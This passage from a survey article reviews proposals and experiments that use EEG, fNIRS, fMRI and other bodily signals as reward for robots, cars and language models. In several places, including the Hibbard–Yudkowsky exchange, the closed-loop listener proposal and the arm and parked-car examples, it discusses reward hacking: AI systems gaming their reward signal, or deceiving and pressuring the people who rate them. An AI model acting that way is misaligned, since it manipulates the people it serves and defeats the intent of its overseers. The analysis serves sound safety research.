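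Yudkowsky (2006), under the same subject line, agreed that a superintelligence could see the difference. But it could still classify the two things in a way the designers don't want. Suppose the training examples are three smiling people, marked positive, and some dogs, cats and boats, marked negative. The rule "a smiling person" fits all these examples, and so does "anything with the shape of a smile". The two rules classify smileys differently, and nothing in a picture of a smiley shows which rule the designers had in mind. More computing power does not help, because both rules already fit the examples perfectly.

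Yudkowsky's chapter illustrated this with a well-known but possibly untrue story about a neural network that the US Army trained to find camouflaged tanks. All the photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and all those without came from sunny days, so the network learned to recognise the weather. The same photographs and labels would have been just as suitable for training a weather detector.

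When Hibbard alleges a contradiction, he also overlooks that the 2001 design separates the recogniser from the rest of the machine. The machine's general model of the world may accurately represent that a smiley is not a person. But the design fixes the recogniser in advance, and the machine learns to raise the recogniser's output, so the accuracy of its world model has no effect on what earns a reward. A machine capable of controlling the galaxy could therefore still have a recogniser that gives smileys a high score.

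Hibbard was right that the smiley is a weak example. Designers could include smileys among the negative examples, and even the software of 2006 could learn the difference. The general problem remains, because designers can only label the cases they think of. A powerful machine searches for whatever scores highest, which may be something nobody has ever seen.

By this time Hibbard had abandoned the fixed recogniser. In a design from 2004, one set of learning processes keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, and its reward is agreement from the people it currently recognises. A second set learns how to act, and its reward is happiness as the first set defines it. This is an improvement, since people could tell the machine that a mannequin does not count. But the design is partly circular, because anything the machine wrongly recognises as a person gets a say in who counts as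 a person. It also relies on behaviour again, because people have to express their agreement. Yudkowsky replied that the new design just moves the old problem, with the machine producing tiny loudspeakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" instead of tiny smileys.

Yudkowsky's email quotes further conditions that Hibbard wanted critics to assume. The machine would count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it gains nothing by killing unhappy people. It would average people's happiness, or combine it in some other way that gives the machine no reason simply to increase or reduce the number of people. It would also give unhappiness more weight than happiness. Each condition blocks a particular failure that someone had already thought of. Yudkowsky called the list "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic".

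The drug objection is the stronger of the two original objections because it does not depend on any error by the recogniser. Under the 2004 design, people could object that a drugged state is not happiness, but those who had already taken the drug might sincerely agree that it is. Hibbard's one good counterargument was that the same objection applies to any definition of values in terms of something a machine can observe. For example, a machine can also get high ratings by deceiving or pressuring the people who give them. The objection therefore shows that both behaviour and happiness are dangerous as the only reward for a machine with great power over people, not that behaviour is the better source of reward.

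### Brain recordings as extra data

The 2021 essay, published on the forum LessWrong, is about brain-computer interfaces, devices that record neural activity and send the recordings to a computer. Most of its ideas came from conversations with the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. People had already proposed using such devices to make humans more intelligent or to merge them with AI. The essay considers a more modest use, which is helping AI systems learn how people think and what they value. It suggests that recordings might supply more data per hour than typing, and might include data about how a person arrived at an answer as well as the answer itself.

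The first suggestion concerns imitative amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with help from copies of an AI model, developers train the model to imitate the assisted person, and the process repeats with the improved model. The model may learn to produce the same sentences as the person by an entirely different kind of thinking. Developers could train it to imitate some of the person's brain recording along with the sentences, which might push it towards human ways of thinking. They could instead give it the recording as extra information and train it to imitate only the sentences. Hubinger considered the second version harder to set up, because machine learning does not usually work that way.

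The second suggestion is closer to a reward. In some safety methods, a person approves or rejects what a model has done, or judges a debate between two models. A yes or no contains very little information. A brain recording could show how strongly the judge approves, and perhaps whether something in the answer made them uneasy. Someone would first have to train a decoder to link the signals to feelings, and the essay leaves open whether the result would be any better than asking for a score from 1 to 10.

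Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on neuroscience, added in a comment that a recording might provide many scores at once. One answer might rate 4 out of 10 for approval, 6 for cringiness, 1 for grossness, 7 for funniness and 2 for excitement. Nobody can introspect on fifteen such scales at the same time, but Byrnes thought all the reactions were present in the brain.

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, and fifteen such scores carry at most 50. The real gain would be much smaller, because the scores would be noisy and overlap, as grossness and cringiness probably do. Byrnes also pointed out that several of the relevant brain areas lie deep and are hard to record, so sweating and fleeting facial expressions might work better. He had no opinion on whether fifteen scores would make AI any safer than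 one. With fifteen scores, developers would have to decide how much funniness makes up for how much grossness, because a reward is a single number.

The last suggestion is to use recordings to narrow down the possible descriptions of a person's values, as Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew later proposed. The essay's author found it hard to say more without a detailed theory of how the brain represents values. Another commenter objected that more data could make some designs worse. Some AI systems accept human correction because they are uncertain about what people want, and a system that predicts people accurately may lose that reason. The commenter argued that researchers first need a method with a principled argument that more data leads to better results.

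The essay reports no experiments, though its author thought small ones with EEG or fNIRS could already teach researchers a lot. The safety researchers the author asked knew of no work in their field that used even heart rate or facial expression. They said this was partly because language-only research was cheaper and looked more promising.

### When a recording is worth its cost

The test that Donoso cites, whether brain data cost less than behavioural data or reveal what behaviour cannot, comes from Patrick Mineault and colleagues.

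Speech conveys about 39 bits per second, faster than any of the brain decoders described here. One estimate puts the limit for many other kinds of visible behaviour at 10. Surgically implanted electrodes have decoded attempted speech at about 13 bits per second, and fMRI has decoded text at about 7. EEG reached 1.3 bits per second in free spelling and nearly 17 in spelling systems where the user stares at flickering targets, but the latter task has little to do with natural reactions. fNIRS reached less than 0.1 in a simple three-way classification. The decoding figures don't show how fast a decoder could read approval or discomfort, because they come from tasks such as spelling, moving a cursor or identifying a picture, where the experimenters can check the answer.

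Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, worked out the cost question mathematically for a simplified case. A model has to predict a target from many features of its input. People's brains respond to some of those features and ignore others. The model first learns from recordings which features the brain responds to, and then pays a penalty for relying on the rest when it learns the target. It needs recordings only during training. The value of a recording is an exchange rate ρ:

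$$\varepsilon(n_B,\,n_T)=\varepsilon(0,\;n_T+\rho\,n_B)$$

Here ε is the model's error after training on n_B recordings and n_T labelled examples. If the labels are users' ratings of a writing assistant, each recording replaces two ratings when ρ is 2, while replacing one rating takes ten recordings when ρ is 0.1.

In this model, the recordings help by showing what to ignore. For example, if they show that readers barely respond to paragraph length, the assistant can stop treating length as important. The exchange rate falls as recordings accumulate because there is only so much to learn about what the brain ignores. The benefit runs out sooner if the brain ignores something the task depends on.

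With a large budget, buying recordings makes sense only if the following quantity is greater than 1:

$$F=\frac{c_T}{c_B}\cdot\frac{d_x-d_\ell}{d_x}\cdot\frac{\sigma_y^2}{\delta}$$

The first fraction is the cost of a label divided by the cost of a recording. The second is the share of the input's dimensions that do not affect the recorded brain activity. The third compares the noise in the labels, σ_y², with δ, which measures how hard it is to learn anything useful from the brain. If a recording costs 20 times as much as a label and 90% of the dimensions do not affect the recorded activity, the third fraction has to be above 22.

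Lewis and colleagues simulated fMRI recordings of people looking at pictures, with settings deliberately chosen to favour brain data. Even so, recordings were not worth buying when each cost 20 times as much as a label. The real ratio is probably higher. If a labeller earns $15 an hour and works at the same pace as the scanner, the fMRI cost of $935 to $1,093 an hour given earlier makes each recording 62 to 73 times as expensive as a label. They conclude that brain data are worth collecting only under narrow cost conditions, and only as a small supplement.

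The model is linear, unlike brains and most tasks, so the exact thresholds will not carry over to a real system. But one result is still relevant to experiments: recordings unrelated to the task can slightly improve a trained model, because the added penalty makes it less likely to fit noise in the labels. An experiment that finds a small benefit from brain data therefore needs a comparison with meaningless recordings, such as the same data in scrambled order.

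Lewis and colleagues assume that correct labels exist and can be bought, so their calculation does not cover information that behaviour cannot reveal. Mineault and colleagues suggest several candidates for such information, including moral judgements, split-second reactions that people cannot explain, and states such as intent or malice that may conflict with what a person does. These uses are attractive but the hardest to verify, because when behaviour reveals less about a state, researchers have less to check a decoder against.

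### A brain signal added to ratings

Donoso proposes "reinforcement learning from human brain" as an extension of RLHF. People would still rate a language model's answers, but while wearing an EEG headset or lying in an fMRI scanner. Donoso, the paper's only author, works at Ouroboros Neurotechnologies in Lausanne, and neurotechnology companies would benefit if AI developers started buying brain data.

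The proposal concentrates on brain regions involved in valuation. Donoso names the ventral striatum, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the orbitofrontal cortex, the amygdala and the insula. The amygdala helps mark things as important, and the insula contributes to sensing the state of the body and to various emotions.

Donoso suggests different uses for different signals:

- Signals of reward or value could count as a direct expression of preference, next to the rating.
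- Signals of negative feeling could reduce the reward for an answer.
- Signals of confidence could determine how much weight a rating gets, so that a hesitant judgement counts for less than a firm one.
- Signals of novelty could pick out surprising answers for closer evaluation.

Using confidence seems the safest of these, because the person's stated judgement still decides which answer is better. If the decoder is wrong, some ratings get too much weight and others too little, but a poor answer does not earn a reward just for producing a pleasant reaction. Penalising negative feeling is riskier, because a correct medical answer may upset the reader, and a penalty would teach the model to soften it or leave it out.

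For the use of value signals, Donoso gives a formula. In the notation used earlier for RLHF, it is:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)+\alpha\,B(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The only new term is B, a single number that researchers derive from the brain signal for each prompt and answer, and α sets its weight.

The choice of α matters when ratings and brain signals disagree. Suppose an honest criticism of a user's paragraph gets a score of 1.0 from the reward model and 0.2 from the brain signal, while a flattering answer gets 0.8 and 0.9. Ignoring the penalty, the criticism gets the higher total if α is below about 0.29, and the flattery does if α is above that. The formula doesn't determine which source is right, so developers would need to know when people's brains are a better guide than their ratings, which is the question brain data were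 supposed to help answer.

During training, a language model produces huge numbers of answers that nobody reads, so Donoso allows the brain term to be either measured or predicted. Researchers would record some people's reactions, train a second model to predict those reactions from the text, and use its predictions for the remaining answers. The language model's reward would then come from a prediction of a brain signal, and that signal is itself an imperfect sign of how much someone values the answer. Training could favour answers for which the prediction is too high, as can happen with an ordinary reward model.

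Donoso says that adding EEG to a rating session should increase its cost only marginally, which is a fairer comparison than the price of a separate brain study. But the ventral striatum, the amygdala and the insula lie too deep for EEG to record well, and fMRI, which can reach them, costs far more. Donoso hopes that models will learn to predict fMRI activity from EEG. These predictions would add uncertainty and could recover only activity that leaves some trace in the EEG.

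fMRI's slow response is a smaller problem, because raters judge whole answers and other researchers have already used fMRI to study how people value short texts. For feedback on single words or sentences, Donoso recommends faster methods and suggests using eye tracking to match each signal to the passage the person was reading. In the main proposal, developers would collect all the signals before releasing the model. Donoso also imagines a later, closed-loop version in which a model adjusts the length or tone of its answers to the user's attention or stress, and the user's reactions become new training data.

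A companion method applies the same idea to reasoning. Researchers would record people working through problems and look for signals that their current line of thought is unreliable. A language model would then receive a lower reward for a reasoning step that produces, or would be likely to produce, such a signal. This internal state is closer to doubt than to pleasure, and researchers can check it objectively against whether the step was wrong.

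Donoso describes the paper as theoretical and says that both methods need their own experiments, since the supporting evidence comes from other tasks. Researchers have guided robots with EEG signals of error and reward, and have improved language models with brain data from six people and audio models with brain data from eight. Donoso also cites a 2026 experiment that used EEG to align an image model's outputs with people's preferences. These results make it plausible that noisy brain data can train a model. They don't show that value signals add anything to ratings of a chatbot's answers, and Donoso accepts that nobody yet knows how much data this would take. The paper suggests starting with existing models that predict brain activity, which need no new recordings, then adding EEG headsets to rating sessions that developers have already planned. This order is sensible because little work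 would be wasted if the first stage failed.

### Rewarding a model for its effect on a listener

"Reinforcement learning from brain feedback" makes a different criticism of RLHF, that ratings teach a language model what to say but do not show how its words affect the listener moment by moment. Furman and colleagues propose to record the listener's EEG during a conversation, estimate their mental state several times within a single answer, and use the estimates as a continuous reward, which they describe as involuntary and noisy.

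They model the conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a system that must act without seeing everything that matters. The hidden part is the listener's state of mind, and the EEG provides uncertain clues about it. The system chooses what to say, the listener's state changes, and the EEG provides new clues.

Training has three phases. Developers first train the language model on examples of good conversation. They then calibrate the models that predict a listener's mental state from EEG. Finally, they apply reinforcement learning with a reward that combines the accuracy of the predictions, "cognitive resonance" between the listener and the language model's words, and the goals of the particular application.

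Each part could go wrong. A system can predict listeners' reactions accurately by understanding them better, but also by giving bland answers that everyone reacts to in the same way. Resonance is more desirable when a teacher explains fractions than when a salesperson explains a loan. The application's goals may be those of the company that runs the system rather than the listener's. Furman and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem by listing the boundary between empathic and persuasive computing among the ethical questions to examine.

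Donoso's main method collects reactions in advance from people whose job is to evaluate answers. Furman and colleagues instead put the listener in a closed loop, where the system learns from the changes it causes. The signal is then more relevant to communication because it comes from the person the answer is meant to help. The loop also gives the system a direct incentive to produce whatever state the reward favours.

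Isaac is a prototype with an outlined plan for testing, but two central claims are still hypotheses. The first is that a model will keep its improved communication skills when it talks to people who are not wearing EEG equipment. The method's practical value depends heavily on this, since few chatbot users will want to wear a headset. The second is that the system could work as a "data engine", in which conversations with headset wearers produce recordings matched to text, the recordings improve the decoders, and better decoders improve the next round of training.

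The second hypothesis, if true, would also benefit Arctop, a company that makes software for interpreting brain signals. *Arctop and the Intelligence Layer for Brain Data* (Carter, 2026) introduces Furman as its co-founder and chief executive. The profile *Dan Furman* says he founded it in 2016 with Eitan Kay, who also co-wrote the proposal. Arctop's *Neural Newsroom* lists more than $10 million in investment and a patent portfolio that includes "empathic computing systems". These interests are a good reason for researchers without a stake in the company to run the tests, though they don't make the hypotheses false.

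The first hypothesis is fairly easy to test. Researchers could train three copies of a language model, one with listeners' EEG matched to the right conversations, one with EEG from the wrong conversations, and one with ordinary ratings that cost the same to collect. New listeners without headsets would then talk to all three, and the researchers would measure how much the listeners understood and remembered. Comparing the first two copies would show whether any improvement came from the listeners' reactions or just from the extra training. If the copy trained on matched EEG did no better than the one trained on ratings, there would be little reason to collect EEG.

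*Towards generative AI based fMRI paradigms* (Gallitto, 2025) also uses the name "reinforcement learning with brain feedback", but for a method of studying the brain rather than training an assistant. An algorithm searches for the image that produces the strongest response in a person's brain. The first tests varied the contrast and flicker of a checkerboard.

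## Brain and body reactions as reward for robots, games and driving

Robotics researchers have already tried training machines on people's reactions, which the proposals for language models only describe. Most of their experiments use the error-related potential, the brain's response to a mistake. The response is quick, people produce it without trying, and researchers can choose when the mistake happens. Most of the machines are simulated, and in many experiments nobody watches them while they learn.

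### How the brain reacts to a mistake

An error-related potential is a brief pattern of voltage changes at the scalp, seen mainly over the front and middle of the head. Poole and Lee describe a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after the triggering event and a positive peak 200 to 500 milliseconds after it. Xavier Fidêncio, Grün and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning*, list seven types, classified by what triggers them. People produce one type when they make a mistake themselves and another when they learn that a choice was wrong. The two most useful types for training machines occur when a person watches a machine do something wrong and when a machine misinterprets the person's command.

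The response indicates that the machine made a mistake, but not which action would have been correct. If a robot can only turn left or right and turning left was a mistake, it should have turned right. If it can move in six directions, five candidates remain. Reinforcement learning can still use the response because it needs only a score for what the machine did, not the correct action.

A robot needs feedback on the move it has just made, so the software has to recognise the response from a single event. In *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training* (Vukelić, Bui and colleagues, 2023), participants watched a simulated robot arm carry a block towards a target, one step at a time. For each step, the software filtered the EEG to keep only slow changes, between 1 and 10 cycles per second. It took the stretch from 0.2 seconds before the movement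 to 1 second after it, and subtracted the average voltage before the movement so that all the stretches began at the same level. A small neural network called EEGNet then used the part from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the movement to estimate the probability of an error response. The network had learned from other steps watched by the same person, for which the researchers knew whether the arm had moved correctly.

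Each participant in this first experiment watched 500 steps, about 100 of them wrong. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen wrong step got a higher error probability than a randomly chosen correct one; guessing would give 50%. The result was 91% for nine people wearing a cap with 64 gel electrodes, and the same when the network used only 16 of them. It was 84% for seven other people wearing a cap with 20 dry electrodes, which is much quicker to fit. Simple linear classifiers reached about 67% with the dry cap.

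Conditions outside the laboratory are less controlled. In *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had people observe a maze task with visual, auditory and tactile feedback, and they note that errors are harder to decode when these cues conflict. Surprise also matters, because brain responses of this general kind tend to be larger for rare events. Experimenters usually make 20 to 30% of the machine's actions wrong, but a robot at the start of its training may get most of its actions wrong, so its mistakes might not surprise the person watching.

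### From brain response to reward

Designers often give a robot a sparse reward, with points for finishing the task, a penalty for collisions and nothing in between. A robot that starts with random movements may almost never finish, so it has little to learn from. A dense reward adds points for partial progress, but a programmer has to work out what counts as progress. Many of these experiments are based on the idea that an observer's brain activity could provide the missing feedback.

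Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, combine the two sources like this:

$$r_{\text{total}}=r_{\text{env}}+\alpha\,(0.5-p)$$

Here r_env is the task's own reward, p is the decoder's estimate of the probability that the observer perceived an error, and α is the weight of the brain signal. When p is 0.5, the decoder can't tell whether the observer perceived an error, so the brain signal adds nothing to the reward.

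Suppose a robot arm has to carry a can across a cluttered table, and α is 0.3. One training step goes as follows:

1. The arm moves left, towards a bottle.
2. The observer sees this, and the decoder puts the probability of an error response at 0.8.
3. The arm has neither finished nor hit anything, so the task's own reward is 0.
4. The total reward is 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.8), or −0.09.
5. The algorithm stores the situation, the move, the reward and the new situation. When it next learns from this memory, it lowers its estimate of how good it is to move left there, and the policy becomes slightly less likely to do so.

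With the task reward alone, the arm could have learned only by hitting the bottle. If the decoder had returned 0.2, the same move would have earned +0.09.

Under this formula, an arm that moves about harmlessly, with p around 0.3, earns 0.06 on every step, or 60 points over 1,000 steps. If finishing the task ends the episode and earns less than that, the arm does better by never finishing. The weight therefore has to be large enough to guide the arm but small enough that finishing the task earns more than moving about.

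### Training with a live observer

In 2017 researchers in Bremen used the error-related potential as a robot's only reward. A person made one of three hand gestures, and a robot arm responded by moving left, right or forward. The robot had to learn which gesture called for which movement. The reward was 1 when the software detected no error response and 0 when it detected one. The learning algorithm had a small head start because the researchers first gave it a few examples of each gesture with perfect feedback.

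In a simulated version with seven participants, the software detected error responses with an average balanced accuracy of 91%, with individual figures from 84% to 99%. In a test with a real arm and seven participants, two of whom had also done the simulation, the average was 90% and individual figures ran from 73% to 98%. The simulated robot made significantly fewer mistakes in the second half of a session than in the first. This shows that the robot learned, but not whether it would have learned faster from button presses. The real robot did worst with people whose error responses the software often missed, because each missed response rewarded a wrong movement.

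This arrangement needs a person for as long as the robot is learning. *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (2019) describes a way to shorten the person's involvement. A person watches a machine navigate, and a second model learns from their decoded EEG which actions tend to get approval. That model guides the machine's early exploration, while the machine learns its final policy from the sparse task reward. The researchers first tested this with a program that knew the best move and gave wrong feedback about as often as an EEG decoder would. With people's real EEG, the machine learned better than it did from either the sparse reward alone or a richer hand-written one.

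Vukelić and colleagues applied this method to their simulated arm in a second experiment. Three people gave feedback through live EEG, and three others pressed one key for correct moves and another for incorrect ones. EEG feedback sped up learning, and performance was comparable to that with key presses. But with only three people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a substantial difference.

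Before each step in both experiments, a green arrow showed the observer which way the arm should move, which a program had calculated from the shortest path to the target. The observers only had to notice whether the arm followed the arrow. This is a fair test of whether a brain signal can train a robot, but the program could have given the same feedback itself without any mistakes.

Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues trained a program to recognise which hand movement a person was imagining. They intended to use error responses as the reward, but in the learning test they replaced the decoded responses with the true answers, so the program received perfect feedback. Their result supports the learning algorithm but does not show that it works with real error responses.

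### Interest and facial expression as reward

Involuntary feedback can come from the body as well as the brain. In *Towards personalized human AI interaction*, Shih, Jangraw and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated car to slow down near things that interested its passenger. Their decoder detected this interest from EEG, a widening pupil and a longer gaze.

The car followed another vehicle along a street with objects in the side alleys. It earned 1 point for staying between 5 and 60 metres behind the other vehicle and lost 10 for leaving this range. It also gained 3 points while an object classified as interesting was in view, and lost 1 point for an uninteresting one. There were three uninteresting objects for every interesting one, so a car that gave them all equal time gained nothing from them.

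Training with a passenger on board would have taken many hours, so the researchers used data from an earlier experiment in which people rode through a virtual city. A computer vision system extended the decoded labels to similar objects that nobody had looked at. During training, the software gave wrong rewards as often as each person's decoder had made mistakes. The car learned to favour interesting objects for eight of the ten people, and passengers got about 20% more time to look at them. It failed for the other two because their signals were too noisy.

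"Interest" had a narrow meaning here. In the earlier experiment, the researchers told people to count objects of a particular category, such as grand pianos. The decoder therefore detected objects that people had been told to look for, which is easier to check than detecting objects they personally liked.

Other systems have learned from facial expressions. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) describes one that treated a happy expression as a positive reward and a sad one as a negative reward, and another that updated a policy in real time from facial expressions and gestures. Some of these methods require people to adjust their expressions deliberately, as *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* points out, which makes the signal closer to a button press than to an involuntary reaction.

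### Replaying old recordings to a robot arm

Two studies from 2025 tested error responses on a harder task, in which a simulated arm with several joints had to move an object to a goal without hitting the things around it. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, compared EEG feedback with a sparse reward and with a dense reward based on closeness to an ideal path. Near the end of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with EEG feedback, 0% with the sparse reward and 54% with the dense one. They ran each condition five times, starting the software from a different random seed each time.

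The later study, by Kim and colleagues, introduced the formula given above and varied the weight of the brain signal:

| Weight α | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

A weight of 0.3 gave the best success rate. At 0.5 the arm collided least but also succeeded least, less often than with no brain signal. Three of the five weights increased collisions. Results varied widely, so the order of neighbouring weights is uncertain. The researchers suggest that a heavy weight amplifies the decoder's noise and makes the arm too cautious. The reward for harmless movement could also have contributed. The best weight also depends on the set-up. In the earlier study, which used 1 − p instead of 0.5 − p, the highest of three weights, 0.7, worked best.

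Both studies used the same public recordings of 12 people watching a robot behave correctly or incorrectly. For each person, the researchers trained a decoder on the other 11. Accuracy was mostly between 70% and 90%, but for some people it was barely above chance. In the later study, EEG feedback with a weight of 0.3 sped up learning for nearly all 12. In the earlier study, EEG feedback did better than the dense reward for some people and worse for others.

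These 12 people never saw the simulated arm. While the arm learned, the software played back their old recordings and the decoder turned each one into a reward. This can only work properly if the software plays a reaction to a mistake when the arm makes one, so it needs a rule for deciding when the arm is wrong. Neither paper explains what that rule was. If a rule chose the recordings, the arm was learning from that rule with EEG noise added, whereas playing them in order would have produced feedback with no information about the arm's movements.

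The researchers regard the good results with weak decoders as a sign that the method is robust. The results could also mean that something other than the information in the recordings helped, such as the extra reward on every step. Training the arm on scrambled recordings would help settle this, but neither paper reports such a test.

### Blood-oxygen signals from people watching a robot and two games

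*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, covers only the decoding step. The researchers used an fNIRS headband to record blood oxygen at the front of the brain in 25 people. The tasks were fetching and placing a cube with a robot arm and playing two simple video games, Lunar Lander and Flappy Bird. Participants either watched a program perform the task or performed it themselves. In the watching condition, the program started well and later began to fail, for example by moving the cube smoothly to the wrong place or dropping it.

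The decoder used several seconds of signal to judge whether performance was good or bad, because blood oxygen responds slowly. The researchers measured its performance with F1 scores, which combine the share of cases the decoder finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Random guessing would score 0.50 here. When the decoder was trained on other data from the same people, it scored 0.61 to 0.72, depending on the task. For new people it scored 0.44 to 0.54, about the same as guessing. Adding a fifth of the new person's data raised the average from about 0.49 to 0.55. Some participants said watching the games was boring, which may have weakened their signals.

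The 2026 follow-up by Santaniello and colleagues did train a simulated robot, using recordings of 21 people from the robot task. Unlike the 2025 arm studies, it fed the robot the recorded movements together with the brain signals from the same moments, so each reaction belonged to the right movement. The baseline used the same movements without the brain signals. The researchers then tried the signal in three places in the learning algorithm:

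- Added to the reward, it made little or no difference.
- Used to decide which past experiences the robot should study most, it helped a little.
- Added to the Q-values, the algorithm's estimates of how much reward an action will eventually bring, it helped clearly.

The first result is discouraging for using a brain signal simply as a reward, but the third suggests that the same signal can be useful elsewhere in training. Santaniello and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the decoder's output, and the improvement shrank as the noise increased. This is good evidence that the brain signal contributed to the improvement. The signal helped most at the start of training. Adding it once the robot already succeeded well over 20% of the time brought no improvement.

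The decoders in the follow-up learned from all the participants' data together, so the experiment gives no results for individuals and does not test whether the method works for a new person. Its labels came from near-optimal policies, which are programs that already perform the task well. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may not match what the participants thought of the robot.

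### Predicting a driver's reaction from the scene

Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) removed EEG from the training altogether in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*. They recruited 32 people to drive in a virtual-reality simulator and analysed data from 20, excluding the others for motion sickness or poor engagement. In the main task, the car in front braked without warning and the driver had to avoid hitting it.

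The study focused on a positive peak in the brain response 300 to 500 milliseconds after the car in front braked. The peak was larger when people had to brake themselves than when an AI system braked for them. The researchers interpret it as a sign of surprise and mental effort. It does not indicate that the driver approved or disapproved of anything.

They then trained an encoding model, which predicts a brain response from what a person sees. Given images of the road, it predicted with 82% accuracy whether the response would be strong or weak, where guessing would give about 50%. During reinforcement learning, the simulated car received a penalty equal to the predicted probability of a strong response. It also lost 100 points for a collision and 1 point for almost standing still, and earned points for keeping a good distance. Without the penalty for standing still, the car could avoid surprising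 its driver by staying parked.

The researchers compared this with several other methods, including standard RLHF. For the RLHF version, three people made 2,000 choices between pairs of short driving clips. The driving score below goes up to 100 and falls with unfinished routes and collisions:

| Training method | Emergency braking | Left turn across traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human feedback | 16 | 45 |
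| RLHF from choices between clips | 66 | 49 |
| Predicted brain response | 79 | 57 |

The large gain over reinforcement learning without human feedback in the braking task is impressive. The lead over RLHF is less certain, because scores varied greatly across the five random seeds, with standard deviations of 31 and 39 points in the braking task. The brain data also did not clearly take less time to collect than the choices between clips, which took about ten hours in total. The braking task alone required four sessions of about six minutes from each driver, or about eight hours for the 20 drivers in the analysis, plus the time to fit 64 electrodes to each head.

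It is unclear whether the brain data were necessary. A strong response mostly occurred when the car in front braked and the driver had to react, so the encoding model may have learned to recognise danger. A model trained to predict hard braking from the same images might have produced an equally good penalty without any EEG, but Zhuang and colleagues did not include this comparison. They also don't report how the results would differ if they trained the car on another driver's responses, although a nervous driver and a confident one might want the car to drive differently.

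### Why visible mistakes are an easy case

In all these tasks, the researchers knew what the machine or the observer was supposed to do before they switched on the sensors:

| Task | Source of feedback during training | What defined the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arm that follows gestures | Live EEG | The movement that the gesture stood for |
| Car that slows for interesting objects | Simulated from earlier decoding results | The category that people had to count |
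| Arm that carries a block | Live EEG | The shortest path, shown by an arrow |
| Arm that avoids obstacles | Replayed EEG | Success, collisions and, in the first study, an ideal path |
| Arm that places a cube | Recorded fNIRS | Programs that already did the task well |
| Car that avoids collisions | A model that predicts EEG from images | A finished route without collisions |

These experiments are possible because the correct answers are already known. Researchers use them to label the recordings that train the decoder, and then to check whether the machine has improved. The mistakes are visible, and most happen at a definite moment, so the software can examine the matching stretch of EEG. Nearly everyone also agrees that it is a mistake for a robot to drop the cube.

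These conditions apply even where researchers say they want to capture personal preferences. Kim, Shin and Lee explain that people usually prefer a robot arm to keep some distance from obstacles, even if this takes longer. But they scored the arm against a path fixed in advance, and nobody who watched the simulated arm said which path they preferred. Other researchers have come closer by using EEG to infer which of two robot movements a particular person liked better. Their method performed about as well as explicit feedback, though the choice was simple enough for the person to make by pointing.

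Contested values lack most of these advantages. Suppose a care robot has to decide whether to remind a patient again about medicine he has already refused. One observer thinks the patient should be left in peace and reacts to the reminder as a mistake, while another worries about the patient's health and reacts when the robot stays silent. To train a decoder in the usual way, the researchers would have to label either the reminder or the silence as the error, and so settle the dispute before recording anyone's brain. Armstrong and Mindermann say behaviour cannot supply this kind of normative assumption, and here it would enter through the training labels.

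The researchers could instead train a decoder on mistakes everyone agrees on, such as dropped cubes, and apply it to the care robot. It might then detect which observer was surprised. But good advice can also surprise people, and they may barely react to a bad practice they have seen every day for years. The consequences of the robot's decision might also take weeks to appear, long after the second or so in which an error-related potential occurs.

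## Brain, gaze and mouse signals for language and image models

A fault in a language model's answer is harder to identify than a dropped cube. It may be one word or the whole approach, readers may notice it several sentences later, and they may disagree about whether it is a fault. Researchers have tested whether EEG, eye movements and mouse movements can still show what people think of text and pictures. Most measured only how well the signals predict a reaction. Two of the experiments below also trained language models, and another used EEG to decide when an image generator should try again.

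### Training a language model on readers' EEG

Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, carried out every step from brain signal to trained model. They used existing recordings of 12 people reading about 400 sentences from film reviews, of which 140 were already labelled positive, 137 neutral and 123 negative. The readers saw one sentence at a time and tried to work out its sentiment. They never compared two sentences or said which they preferred.

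The procedure had five steps:

1. Matching EEG to words. An eye tracker had recorded when the reader was looking at each word. The EEG from that period became a list of 840 numbers for the word.
2. Making pairs. Harada and Oseki paired positive sentences with neutral and negative ones, and marked the positive sentence in each pair as preferred.
3. Training the decoder. They took Llama-3-8B, a language model, and replaced its word-predicting output with a single score. It received the words together with the EEG and learned to give the preferred sentence the higher score, as an RLHF reward model does.
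4. Judging new pairs. They divided the sentences into ten groups, trained the decoder on nine of them and had it judge pairs from the tenth. Repeating this for every group produced 3,640 judgements.
5. Training the language model. They used direct preference optimisation to train GPT-2 large, a small and old language model, on the decoder's judgements.

They then had GPT-2 write film reviews, either from scratch or from the first ten words of a neutral or negative review. GPT-4o, a more capable model, picked the more positive of two texts, and a separate sentiment classifier checked the results. The trained GPT-2 wrote more positive text than the original, and the effect grew with the number of training pairs. One test review opened with the question of whether anyone needs a 77-minute film on its subject. The original GPT-2 continued in a sceptical tone, while the trained version answered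 "Absolutely!" and began to praise the film.

### How much the EEG contributed

The decoder's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gave the positive sentence the higher score. Harada and Oseki tried two versions of Llama, and as a control they replaced the EEG with random numbers:

| Input to the decoder | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Text with EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |
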